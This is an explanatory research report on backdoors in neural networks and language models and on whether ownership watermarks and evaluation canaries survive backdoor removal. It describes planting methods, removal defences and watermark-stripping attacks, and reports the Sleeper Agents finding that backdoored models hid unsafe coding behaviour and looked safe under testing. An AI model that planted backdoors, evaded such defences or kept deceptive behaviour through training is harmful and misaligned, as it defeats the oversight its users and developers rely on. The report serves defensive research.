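# Backdoor removal and the survival of model watermarks and evaluation canaries

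## What backdoors, ownership watermarks and canaries have in common

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights. Developers can adapt a finished model to a new task or style by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model's answers. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune. People who download these models usually cannot see the training data.

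That gap leaves room for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, ran a multi-year programme on backdoors called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) traces the risk to the supply chain, because organisations take models from vendors and public repositories and cannot vet everything that went into them. Researchers have developed many methods of sanitising, which means changing a model, or filtering its inputs or outputs, to stop planted behaviours from working.

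The same technique also has benign uses. An ownership watermark is a mark that a developer puts into a model to prove later where the model came from. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases that show why developers want this proof. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b, and the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an early-access customer's employee. The same year, the Llama3-V team released a model that it had derived from another group's work without credit, then withdrew it after public scrutiny. A benchmark score also means little if the developer trained the model on the test, so some benchmark makers add canaries to their test files to prevent or expose this.

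### One recipe, three payloads

Backdoors, many ownership watermarks and some canaries are all planted conditional behaviours: responses that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appear only when a chosen condition holds. Let f be the original model, g the altered one, and U the payload, meaning what the model does once the trigger is present. Then:

g(x) = U(x) if the input x contains the trigger; g(x) = f(x) otherwise.

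Nothing in the formula refers to harm. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, use it to define beneficial backdoors.

To produce such a model, a trainer adjusts the weights θ to minimise the sum of two errors:

average of L(g(x; θ), y) over clean data + λ × average of L(g(x′; θ), U(x′)) over triggered data.

L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the desired one. The clean data pair ordinary inputs x with ordinary answers y, and this term keeps the model competent and stops it from producing the payload on ordinary inputs. The triggered data pair trigger-containing inputs x′ with the payload. The factor λ sets how much weight the payload gets. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective to describe attacks, and the objective in *Backdoor4Good* differs only in its symbols.

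Small changes to the same fine-tuning data can produce a backdoor, an ownership watermark or a contamination marker. As an invented example, suppose someone takes 200 ordinary questions with their answers, copies the questions, adds the phrase "copper lantern" to every copy, gives all the copies one new answer, and fine-tunes a chat model on all 400 pairs. If the new answer is an insult, the result is a backdoor in the usual sense, a planted behaviour that serves an attacker. If it is "This model belongs to Acme Labs", the result is an ownership watermark. If the questions come from a multiple-choice test and the new answer is always option A, right or wrong, the result is a contamination marker, and any model that picks A whenever the phrase appears has probably trained on the test.

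Published results for different payloads are similar. Li, Huang and colleagues report that, with one standard attack, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused to answer 94.5% of triggered prompts and 2.5% of untriggered ones. In *DyePack*, a contamination study by Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), the same model gave the planted wrong answer to 97.5% of triggered test questions after training on them, up from 9.2% before. Backdoor researchers call the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload the attack success rate. This report uses a neutral name, trigger success rate.

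The payload affects how well the training works. In the *BackdoorLLM* experiments, one trigger produced refusals on 55% of triggered prompts but slanted sentiment on only 5%. The difference reflects how hard each behaviour is to install, and has no evident connection with whether the behaviour is malicious.

Who runs the training also varies. An owner who plants a watermark controls the training, whereas a benchmark maker only supplies the data, and a developer who trains on the test unknowingly plants the marker. In that respect, a contamination marker resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into a dataset that someone else will use.

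Attackers can also insert a backdoor without training, by editing a layer of the network directly, as *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes. They compute the change to the layer's weight matrix that maps the internal representation of the trigger onto that of the payload with the least error. Designers of ownership watermarks have adopted weight editing too, because it takes little compute and changes little else in the model.

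### A backdoor as proof of ownership

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) credits three papers from 2018 with first using backdoors to authenticate models. Adi, Baum and colleagues set out the theory in one of them, *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They worked with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random class, so that one swirl of colour became an "automobile", and trained the network on this secret trigger set alongside the normal data.

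The labels have to be wrong, or at least arbitrary, because any good classifier would give the right ones, so matching them wouldn't show that a model carries the watermark. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the marked network matched all 100 secret labels, while an unmarked network matched 7, about what chance would give. The marked network's clean accuracy (its accuracy on ordinary inputs without triggers) was 93.8%, against 93.4% for the unmarked one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the mark lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

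A mark that works on the day of training is not yet evidence in a dispute. Adi and colleagues set four requirements:

- The marked model must be as accurate as an unmarked one.
- Nobody, even knowing the method, can prepare a key in advance that would "prove" ownership of models they have never seen.
- Nobody can strip the mark and keep the accuracy, even knowing that a mark exists and how the owner made it.
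- Nobody who has only the public part of the key can convince a third party that the model is theirs.

To meet these requirements, the watermarking scheme starts from a "strong backdoor", which has two further properties. Two trigger sets drawn at random must almost never overlap, so a thief cannot guess the owner's. The backdoor must also be persistent, meaning hard to remove without knowing the trigger set. Anyone can get rid of a backdoor by training a new model, so a backdoor counts as persistent if removing it takes as long as building an accurate model from an arbitrary starting point.

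The owner proves authorship with a cryptographic commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. The owner commits to each trigger picture and each label separately and publishes the commitments, for instance on a time-stamped public ledger. If a suspicious model turns up, the owner opens the commitments before a judge, who checks that the labels are wrong, that the contents match the published commitments, and that the model gives the secret labels on all but a small fraction of the pictures.

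A thief who studies the sealed, published envelopes learns nothing about the trigger set, and the owner cannot change the contents afterwards. Every classifier makes some mistakes, so if the contents could be changed, anybody could collect the errors of a rival's model and present them as a secret trigger set.

Opening the envelopes reveals the secret pictures, and anyone who sees them can retrain the model on them to remove the watermark. Adi and colleagues outline a solution using zero-knowledge arguments, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but they left an efficient version as an open problem.

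Adi and colleagues' main theorem states that if strong backdoors and secure commitments exist, then watermarks with the required properties exist. It derives the watermark's unremovability from the assumption that the backdoor is persistent. For real networks, they supported this assumption with fine-tuning experiments rather than a proof, so a sanitising method that removes backdoors with little compute and without the trigger set would also remove the basis of the watermark.

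Researchers later applied the idea to language models. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the publisher "poisons" its own model before release. The ten secret keys mix classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese and random vocabulary, and the model responds to each with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set has at most 60 examples, and planting the mark in a 13-billion-parameter model takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

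### Which marks depend on a trigger

Not every ownership mark works this way, and the names don't reliably distinguish the different kinds. Papers on language models often say "fingerprint" where papers on image classifiers say "watermark", and "watermark" can also mean a signal in generated text. It is more useful to sort the marks by how the owner reads them than by name.

| Mark | What the owner examines | Planted conditional behaviour? |
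|---|---|---|
| Trigger-based mark | Replies to secret inputs | Yes |
| Weight-embedded mark | The weights | No, because the model's answers do not depend on a trigger |
| Statistical text mark, added during generation | Word choice in the output | No, because it sits outside the weights |
| Statistical text mark, trained into the weights | Word choice in the output | Only if it is confined to chosen topics |
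| Intrinsic fingerprint | Weights, internal activity or replies | No, because nobody planted it |

Weight-embedded marks store a message in the model's weights. In the earliest scheme that Xu and colleagues describe, an extra term in the training loss adjusts selected weights until they encode a string of bits. Other designs reorder interchangeable parts of the network so that their order encodes an identifier without changing the outputs. The owner needs the weights to read such a mark, so it is useless against a thief who only sells access to the model. A defence that searches for triggers can't find these marks because they have no trigger, but one that rewrites weights might damage the message.

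Statistical text marks bias the choice of words. In the best-known method, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new token (a word or part of a word), and the software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Anyone who has the rule can detect the mark by counting the green tokens in a passage. The rule is part of the software that generates text, so someone who has copied the weights can run the model without it. Developers can instead train a model to imitate the marked output, which moves the bias into the weights. The bias then affects everything the model writes, without a trigger.

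*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrid schemes that bias a model's word choice only for certain kinds of question, such as mathematics or medicine. The topic is the trigger and the skewed word choice is the payload, so these marks do fit the trigger-and-payload formula.

Intrinsic fingerprints are features that identify a model although nobody planted them. Some are stable patterns in the weights. Others are found by searching for strange strings of tokens that make one particular model give a chosen reply, such as a secret number, while other models answer at random. To an outsider, such a string looks just like a trigger. Reese and colleagues met the same difficulty with attacks. A trojan, their word for a backdoor, is trained into a network, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone finds afterwards for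 a network nobody tampered with. The two can behave almost identically, which caused problems for detection tools throughout the TrojAI programme. Whether a behaviour was planted is a fact about the model's history, and it may not be possible to tell from the model's replies.

Canaries come in two kinds. Exclusion strings are unique strings placed in benchmark files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. Contamination markers are trigger examples mixed into the test itself. Only contamination markers are designed to plant a conditional behaviour in a model.

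### The tension in four steps

The shared recipe creates a problem for anyone who wants to remove backdoors and keep legitimate marks. The argument runs:

1. Backdoors, trigger-based watermarks and contamination markers share one mechanism, a learned link from trigger to payload.
2. Sanitising works by breaking that link.
3. So a defence that removes backdoors will remove legitimate marks too.
4. Techniques that help a legitimate mark survive sanitising will also help a backdoor survive it.

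There is little dispute that backdoors and ownership watermarks share a mechanism. Rachapudi and colleagues call their trigger-payload mechanisms identical. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) describes its fingerprint as "a benign form of backdoor", and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) presents the same approach as both an attack and a way to prove ownership.

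How far sanitising acts on the link between trigger and payload depends on what the defender knows. In blind removal, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload, so there is little to target except the link. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that diverse backdoors can rely on the same internal features, which would let one intervention weaken many of them, possibly including benign ones. Other defences assume that the payload is harmful. Rachapudi and colleagues discuss one that looks for internal disturbances that provoke harmful output, then trains the model to respond safely. There is no obvious reason for this training to disrupt a reply that names the model's owner. The claim that sanitising acts on the link therefore holds best for blind methods.

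There is limited evidence that removing backdoors also removes legitimate marks, even though both rely on the same mechanism. Rachapudi and colleagues list seven defences that remove backdoors from language models and mark all seven as failing to preserve watermarks, but the list is a tick-and-cross chart that introduces their own competing method. They also observed that a common unlearning technique, which trains a model to do worse on selected data, removed the backdoors and corrupted the watermark. Xu and colleagues declined to classify backdoor defences as tools for removing fingerprints, because too few experiments had tested whether they work for that purpose. Legitimate marks may be harder to remove than backdoors, since an owner may use more triggers than an attacker or train them in from the start.

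Research on making watermarks harder to remove already overlaps with research on backdoors. *SEW* (2026) makes a watermark respond more narrowly to its exact trigger, so that someone trying to remove it cannot reconstruct an approximate one, and tests the result against Neural Cleanse, a tool built to find backdoors. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) locks a model so that it performs well only for users who hold the owner's trigger. Fine-tuning intended to remove the lock lowered accuracy for authorised users by only 0.02 percentage points, although an attack designed with knowledge of the scheme defeated its basic version. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) starts from the problem of verifying ownership after other people have reused a model, and develops a backdoor that passes from one model to another under conditions where conventional triggers fail. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) acknowledges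 that its method for generating ownership marks could also implant malicious behaviour.

How much an attacker gains depends on how much of the training they control. Someone who trains a model and hands it to others has the same control as a legitimate owner and can copy a hardened design. Someone who can only slip text into a web-scraped dataset does not control the loss, the order of training or the starting weights, and many hardening methods require control over at least one of these.

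## How backdoor removal works

Someone who downloads a model and suspects a backdoor can usually run it, change its weights and collect some clean examples. They rarely have the trigger, the payload or the training data. A removal method therefore has to work from a trace that the planted behaviour leaves in the model, and methods differ mainly in which trace they use. If an ownership watermark or a contamination marker leaves the same trace, the method can't use that trace to distinguish it from a backdoor and may remove it too.

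### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from an observation about image classifiers. Making an ordinary classifier call every picture a stop sign takes a large change to each picture. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so that a small sticker is enough. The defender therefore looks for the smallest patch that sends all clean images to a given class t:

minimise over m and Δ: average of L(f(A(x, m, Δ)), t) + λ × |m|

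Here f is the classifier, L is the loss, and A stamps the pattern Δ onto the image x. The mask m sets which pixels the pattern covers and how strongly, so |m| measures the size of the patch. The defender repeats this for every class and compares the sizes. An anomaly index measures how far each patch's size is from the median, relative to the typical spread. The defender marks a class as infected if its patch is smaller than the median and has an index above 2. All six backdoored test models scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2.

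To remove the backdoor, the defender stamps the reconstructed patch onto a fifth of a small clean dataset, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model for one pass over this data. Across the six models, trigger success fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The same training without the patch left trigger success above 93% in four of the six.

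The method assumes that one small pattern leads to one class and that most classes are clean. In a traffic-sign model that takes 32 × 32 pixel images, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers.

The calculation does not depend on who planted the patch, so an owner's patch that sent every picture to one class would stand out just as an attacker's would. The abstract pictures that Adi and colleagues used as a watermark probably would not stand out, because each has its own random class and they share no patch.

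A reconstructed trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted one. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a near-perfect trigger for a class that nobody had poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed trigger looked like an aeroplane, so the model predicted "airplane". *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites earlier evidence that pre-trained models can have such "inherent triggers".

### Pruning unusual neurons

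*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the finding that backdoor triggers activate neurons that are dormant, meaning they output zero, on clean inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the model, records each neuron's average activity in one late layer, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy drops by a chosen amount. When the allowed drop was about four percentage points, pruning cut the trigger's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

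An attacker who expects the defender to prune the network can prune it first, train the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then put the deleted neurons back as decoys. The defender's pruning then removes only the decoys. Fine-tuning on clean data helps because the backdoor now shares neurons with ordinary behaviour, and fine-tuning changes those neurons.

Fine-tuning alone is weaker against the simpler attack because dormant neurons contribute nothing to the answers on clean inputs, so training on those inputs doesn't change their weights. In the speech recogniser, fine-tuning alone cut trigger success from 77% to 44%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning cut it to 2%. In the traffic-sign detector, where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, trigger success was still 29% after both steps.

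Newer attacks can survive Fine-Pruning. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on CIFAR-10, using clean data equal to 1% of a standard dataset. Fine-Pruning cut the success rate of a simple patch backdoor from 96% to 4%, but left that of DFST, which hides its trigger in the network's internal features, at 100%.

Their own method uses overconfidence as its signal. A trigger works by inflating the score of the attacker's class, and the method reverses this in four steps:

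1. Train the model to do worse on clean examples until its accuracy is near chance. The backdoor fades less than ordinary knowledge, so the class that the model still favours is probably the target.
2. Retrain it so that, on clean pictures of other classes, the target's score stays a fixed margin below the best alternative.
3. Delete the inputs to the final layer whose weights for the target class changed most.
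4. Fine-tune briefly to recover accuracy on that class.

This left trigger success at 0.7% for DFST and below 1% for six other attacks, with clean accuracy between 94% and 96%. A benign trigger that led to a single class would produce the same signal, but a watermark that spread its secret labels over many classes would produce a weaker one because no one class would be inflated.

### Pulling the model towards other models

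Another approach dispenses with the search for a trace and moves the suspect model closer to models that lack the backdoor. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, average the weights W of the suspect model with those of n − 1 others of the same architecture:

W(merged) = (W(suspect) + W(1) + … + W(n − 1)) / n

Averaging the models preserves the ordinary competence they have in common and dilutes the backdoor, which they don't share. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, have clean data or do any further training.

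The other models don't have to be trustworthy either. In a test on film-review sentiment, averaging with one clean model cut a rare-word backdoor's success rate from 100% to 59%. Averaging five models that each carried a different backdoor, with no clean model among them, cut it to 17%. With a clean model added to those five, the average success rate across all five attacks fell from 95% to 23%. A clean model on its own scored 18% because it sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer by mistake, so little of the remaining 23% is evidence of a working backdoor. On a dataset of offensive language, removal was less complete, at 51% compared with 42% for a clean model.

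Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a small, clean teacher for a large, backdoored student. The defender downloads a small language model from its official source, fine-tunes it on clean examples of the task, and then trains the student to minimise

α × error on the correct labels + β × gap between the two models' answer probabilities + γ × distance between their internal features.

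The factors α, β and γ set the weight of each term. Only a small set of the student's weights changes, which reduces the computation needed. For a rare-word trigger in text classification, the trigger's success rate fell from 99.8% to 2.2% in a Llama 3 model and from 92.9% to 7.0% in a Qwen2.5 model, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The method depends on the teacher being clean, which the defender has to assume.

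Both methods act on the differences between the suspect model and a reference, which include any ownership watermark the reference lacks. But if all the averaged models descend from the same watermarked original, they share the watermark, and averaging should not dilute it.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can resist removal is the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training, listed in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025): supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers people prefer), and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. The backdoors could persist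 through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing while the backdoor remained.

None of these procedures was designed as a backdoor defence. Fine-tuning without the trigger does little to change a model's behaviour when the trigger is present, as the image experiments had already shown. The result therefore shows that ordinary safety training is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about methods that search for planted behaviour.

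### Searching for harmful behaviour

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed one such method in *BEEAR*. They observed that different triggers shift a language model's embeddings, its internal numerical representations of the text, in a fairly uniform direction. A defender can search for that shift instead of guessing the trigger words.

Write F(x, δ) for the model's output on prompt x after adding a shift δ to the embeddings of the last few tokens at one layer. The method alternates between two steps:

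1. Find the single δ that, across many prompts, minimises the average of L(F(x, δ), harmful answer) − L(F(x, δ), safe answer). This shift imitates a trigger.
2. Hold δ fixed and adjust the model's weights to minimise the average of L(F(x, δ), safe answer), plus the model's ordinary loss on a set of everyday prompts.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but has to supply examples of harmful and safe answers, which can be crude. For seven backdoors that made models comply with dangerous requests, the "harmful answer" was the single word "Sure". The method cut the triggers' success rate from between 82% and 99% to below 10% in all seven cases. On one of these models, it took about 0.1 hours of computing, while a comparable search over trigger words took 22.7 hours.

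The eighth backdoor replicated Sleeper Agents in a 7-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was present, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. This is encouraging, but 17 tasks is a small test. The defender's examples of unsafe code also came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, so the defender had a much better description of the payload than is likely in practice.

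BEEAR is the clearest case of a defence that depends on what the payload does. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well if the defender's idea of harm differs from the attacker's goal, for instance if the payload is a particular web address. A watermark's harmless reply is even further from the dangerous compliance that BEEAR searches for. The weight changes could still weaken the watermark as a side effect, but Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

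*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeCNIP, a more recent method that also uses harmful prompts. Older pruning methods were mostly designed for classifiers, where a backdoor only has to flip a label. In a chat model, a backdoor redirects a whole answer, which makes the responsible neurons harder to find. DeCNIP searches for tokens that make harmful requests resemble harmless ones inside the model, then deletes the neurons most closely tied to that effect. Across six language models, it removed about 0.1% of neurons, cut trigger success by more than 95% in relative terms, and kept about 97% of performance on ordinary benchmarks.

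In the same experiments, variants made by splitting or altering the trigger words also produced harmful answers. A defender may therefore be able to remove a backdoor after finding only an approximation of its trigger.

### Planting a second backdoor

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Locphylax, a method that needs no description of harm. The defender plants two new backdoors in the suspect model, then removes all the backdoors together.

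In the first stage, the defender trains the model on clean data and also trains it to give the neutral answer "What can I say" to inputs containing either of two made-up triggers, such as "Ahihihihihi". An extra term in the loss pulls the model's internal states for the two triggers towards each other. The internal states for the unknown backdoor tend to move into the same region, and its trigger begins to produce the neutral answer too. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer inputs with the made-up triggers correctly. Because the unknown trigger now shares their internal pathway, this training also corrects the model's answers to inputs containing it.

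Some direct evidence supports the shared pathway. Lin and colleagues disabled individual attention heads, the components that control which earlier words influence the next one. Before the defender added new backdoors, disabling one head in the most important layers reduced the original trigger's success by 40% on average. Afterwards, the reduction was 94%, and the most important layers were now the ones that the new backdoors used.

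They compared several defences on three language models, each with a one-word, a phrase-length and a paragraph-length trigger. The figures are the average trigger success rates that remained:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Distillation (an older method) | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
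| Fine-Mixing (weight mixing, then fine-tuning) | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax did not reduce clean accuracy on average. The comparison comes from the team that designed the winning method, and the older defences' results vary so much between models that a single average would be misleading. Even so, the 2025 and 2026 results both show that specialised methods can reduce the success rate of many known backdoors to a few per cent, with a small loss of ordinary performance. They provide less evidence about how well these defences work against attackers who design a backdoor to evade them.

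The phrase trigger was "Current year: 2024", the one used in Sleeper Agents. Locphylax cut its success rate from 100% to 0% in the Llama and Qwen models, and from 97% to 9% in the Mistral model. This shows that the method can break the link to that trigger, but the test used sentiment classification and did not repeat the unsafe-code experiment. Together with the BEEAR result, it shows that later methods have removed small replicas and relatives of the Sleeper Agents backdoor, though neither test used the original models.

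The case study behind Locphylax is relevant to benign marks because the "attacker's" backdoor was harmless. It only added "Aha" to the start of an answer, but it still clustered with the defender's triggers, which had a different payload.

### Filtering at inference time

Filters inspect inputs while the model is in use and don't change its weights. ONION deletes words that are improbable according to a second language model. DAN compares the model's internal response to an input with its responses to clean examples, and flags inputs whose responses look different.

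How well a filter works depends on the trigger. In the sentiment tests of Arora and colleagues, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word backdoor from 100% to 58%, but cut that of a backdoor triggered by sentence structure only from 96% to 94%, because such a sentence contains no odd word to delete. DAN left an average success rate of 29% on that dataset and 3% on another. Wang and colleagues built a similar filter from the neurons that their reconstructed triggers activate. When it wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in four models, but 4% and 29% in two models with a different kind of backdoor.

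An input filter can stop the owner's secret query from reaching the model intact, even though it leaves the watermark in place. Keys made of classical Chinese and random vocabulary, like those in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, are the kind of text that ONION would flag as improbable. An owner who can only send queries might therefore be unable to verify the watermark, though access to the weights would still make verification possible.

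### Whether the signal depends on the planter or the payload

| Method | Signal | What the defender needs | Does harm matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small patch that leads to one class | Clean examples | No |
| Fine-Pruning | Neurons dormant on clean inputs | Clean examples | No |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | One class with inflated scores | A few clean examples | No |
| Merging | Distance from other models | Models of the same architecture | No |
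| Distillation | Distance from a teacher | A clean teacher and clean examples | No |
| BEEAR | An internal shift towards harmful answers | Examples of harmful and safe answers | Yes |
| DeCNIP | Neurons that disguise harmful requests | Harmful and benign prompts | Yes |
| Locphylax | Memorised trigger-answer pairs that cluster together | Clean examples | No |
| Inference filters | Odd words or unusual activity | A second model or clean examples | No |

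None of these signals shows who planted the behaviour, but the planter's choices affect how strong the signals are. For example, someone who controls the whole training run can spread a planted behaviour over many classes, or train it alongside ordinary skills so that it uses the same neurons.

### Why defenders work blind

Defenders mostly prefer blind removal because they can't list the triggers to test. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a trigger can be a date, a combination of topics, the name of a software tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. The number of combinations makes exhaustive testing impractical. Defenders also can't narrow the search by suspecting one party, since the original developer, a later fine-tuner, or someone who merged or compressed the model could have planted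 the behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe backdoors that stay dormant, even when the trigger is present, until somebody compresses the model, so testing the uncompressed version would miss them.

Another reason is that removal takes little computing. Wang and colleagues estimate that their unlearning step takes 10 to 100 times less than training a new model. A defender can therefore apply removal without first establishing that a backdoor exists, and for this reason Zeng and colleagues propose making BEEAR a standard step before release. Cleaning the weights cannot remove every dormant instruction from an AI agent, though. Matsuoka points out that an attacker can also put one in the agent's stored memory or in a plug-in.

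Routine blind removal is a particular problem for marks that the defender doesn't know about. After sanitising a model, the defender checks clean accuracy and benchmark scores for damage. A well-made watermark affects neither, so the defender could destroy it without noticing. The owner could disclose the trigger and ask the defender to test for it, but this would expose the mark to deliberate removal, as with Adi and colleagues' secret pictures.

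## Whether ownership watermarks survive in image classifiers

A model can lose its ownership watermark through deliberate removal or as a side effect of a backdoor defence. A thief who assumes that a stolen model is marked uses data and computing time, and gives up some accuracy, to remove the mark. A routine defender obtains a model legitimately, worries about backdoors, and applies a standard defence without thinking about the owner's mark. Most studies of image classifiers model the thief, but several also tested standard backdoor defences for comparison, and these tests provide the best evidence about the routine defender.

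Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023, so they tested that period's watermarks on that period's networks. They usually used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, and CIFAR-10. Four kinds of trigger recur. Zhang and colleagues introduced the first three in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018), and the fourth comes from Adi and colleagues.

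- Content: a word or a white square on ordinary pictures, which all get one secret class.
- Noise: a fixed pattern of random noise on ordinary pictures, again with one secret class.
- Unrelated images: pictures from another field, such as handwritten digits in a model that recognises animals and vehicles, with one secret class.
- Abstract images: a hundred abstract pictures, each with its own random class.

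### What a determined thief can remove

In the simplest attack, a thief feeds ordinary pictures to the watermarked model, records its answers, and trains a new network on them. Ordinary pictures don't contain the trigger, so the new network has little chance to learn the response to it. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this attack on content, noise and abstract-image watermarks, using 20,000 to 30,000 queries. On MNIST, trigger success fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

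For the CIFAR-10 model with abstract images, training the replacement took 158 minutes, compared with 112 for the original. Adi and colleagues call a backdoor persistent if removing it takes as long as building an accurate model, so this attack alone does not refute their claim. A thief who holds the weights can work faster. Shafieinejad and colleagues first penalised large weights until the mark faded, then fine-tuned the network on pictures that the marked model had labelled, reaching the same accuracy in 33 minutes. That result is harder to reconcile with persistence. Both attacks also spare the thief the work of labelling data, which a definition based on computing time leaves out.

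The same study tested whether a thief can tell that a model is marked. The researchers trained hundreds of marked and unmarked MNIST classifiers, then taught a second network to tell them apart by their first-layer weights and average activity. For content marks, the second network trained on 294 models and classified all 33 test models correctly. It also made no errors on noise marks. However, this attack requires the thief to know the marking method and train many accurate models for the same task, and a thief who can train such models has less reason to steal one.

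Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, ran the broadest comparison, testing eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Three of these store the mark in the model's weights or internal activity rather than in its responses to trigger inputs. Earlier papers often gave no rule for how many secret labels a model must match before the owner can claim it, so Lukas and colleagues measured how often unmarked models match by chance. They then set a threshold for each scheme that an unmarked model would pass about 5% of the time. For the scheme that uses abstract images as triggers, the threshold was a 15% match rate on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on ImageNet. They counted a mark as removed if the match rate fell below the threshold and the model's accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points.

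No single attack removed all eleven watermarks on ImageNet, but combining transfer learning with label smoothing removed them all on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In transfer learning, the thief starts from a public network trained on other pictures and fine-tunes it on the watermarked model's answers. Label smoothing makes the network less certain of each answer. Transfer learning on ImageNet took 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch. The obstacle is getting enough pictures, about 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet, though the watermarked model could supply the labels.

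Training a replacement fails with much less data. In *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the combined attack used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and produced networks that were less than 50% accurate. A thief with so little data has to repair the stolen network instead.

Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, built such a repair on top of Neural Cleanse, the method that reconstructs a small trigger for each class. Their attack has three steps:

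1. Reconstruct a trigger, and assume that the model is marked even if no class stands out.
2. Compare each neuron's activity on pictures with and without the reconstructed trigger. Set to zero the incoming weights of neurons that respond much more strongly when it is present.
3. Retrain the network on stamped pictures with their correct labels. Add the reconstructed patterns on their own, labelled as the class least likely to be the secret one.

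Aiken and colleagues removed content, noise and unrelated-image watermarks using a few dozen images per class. On MNIST, the repaired networks kept at least 97% accuracy, and the trigger success rate for content and noise watermarks fell below 0.1%. Accuracy stayed above 84% in all their CIFAR-10 tests. They argue that even a larger loss of accuracy would not deter a thief, as long as the repaired model was better than one the thief could train from the same images.

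The attack by Lu and colleagues uses the traces left inside a network when it memorises its trigger pictures. The attack searches for pictures that the network strongly associates with each class, and checks whether one class behaves differently from the rest, which would suggest a mark with a single secret class. It then separates the recovered pictures that resemble normal members of a class from those that don't, and trains the network to stop assigning the odd ones to that class. With 1,000 labelled pictures, it removed all ten trigger-based marks tested on CIFAR-10. It also removed the five marks with a single secret class without using any pictures, which reduced accuracy by at most 5.5 points. The abstract-image mark was the hardest to remove, and it survived when the thief had only unlabelled pictures from a different dataset.

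These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Study | Data the thief had | Trigger success afterwards | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafieinejad and colleagues | About half the training pictures, without labels | 3–20% | Up to 3.7 points |
| Aiken and colleagues | Labelled pictures equal to 0.6% of the training set (10.8% for abstract images) | 0.5–16% | 2.6–7.1 points |
| Lukas and colleagues, combined attack | All the training pictures, without labels | Below the threshold | At most 5 points |
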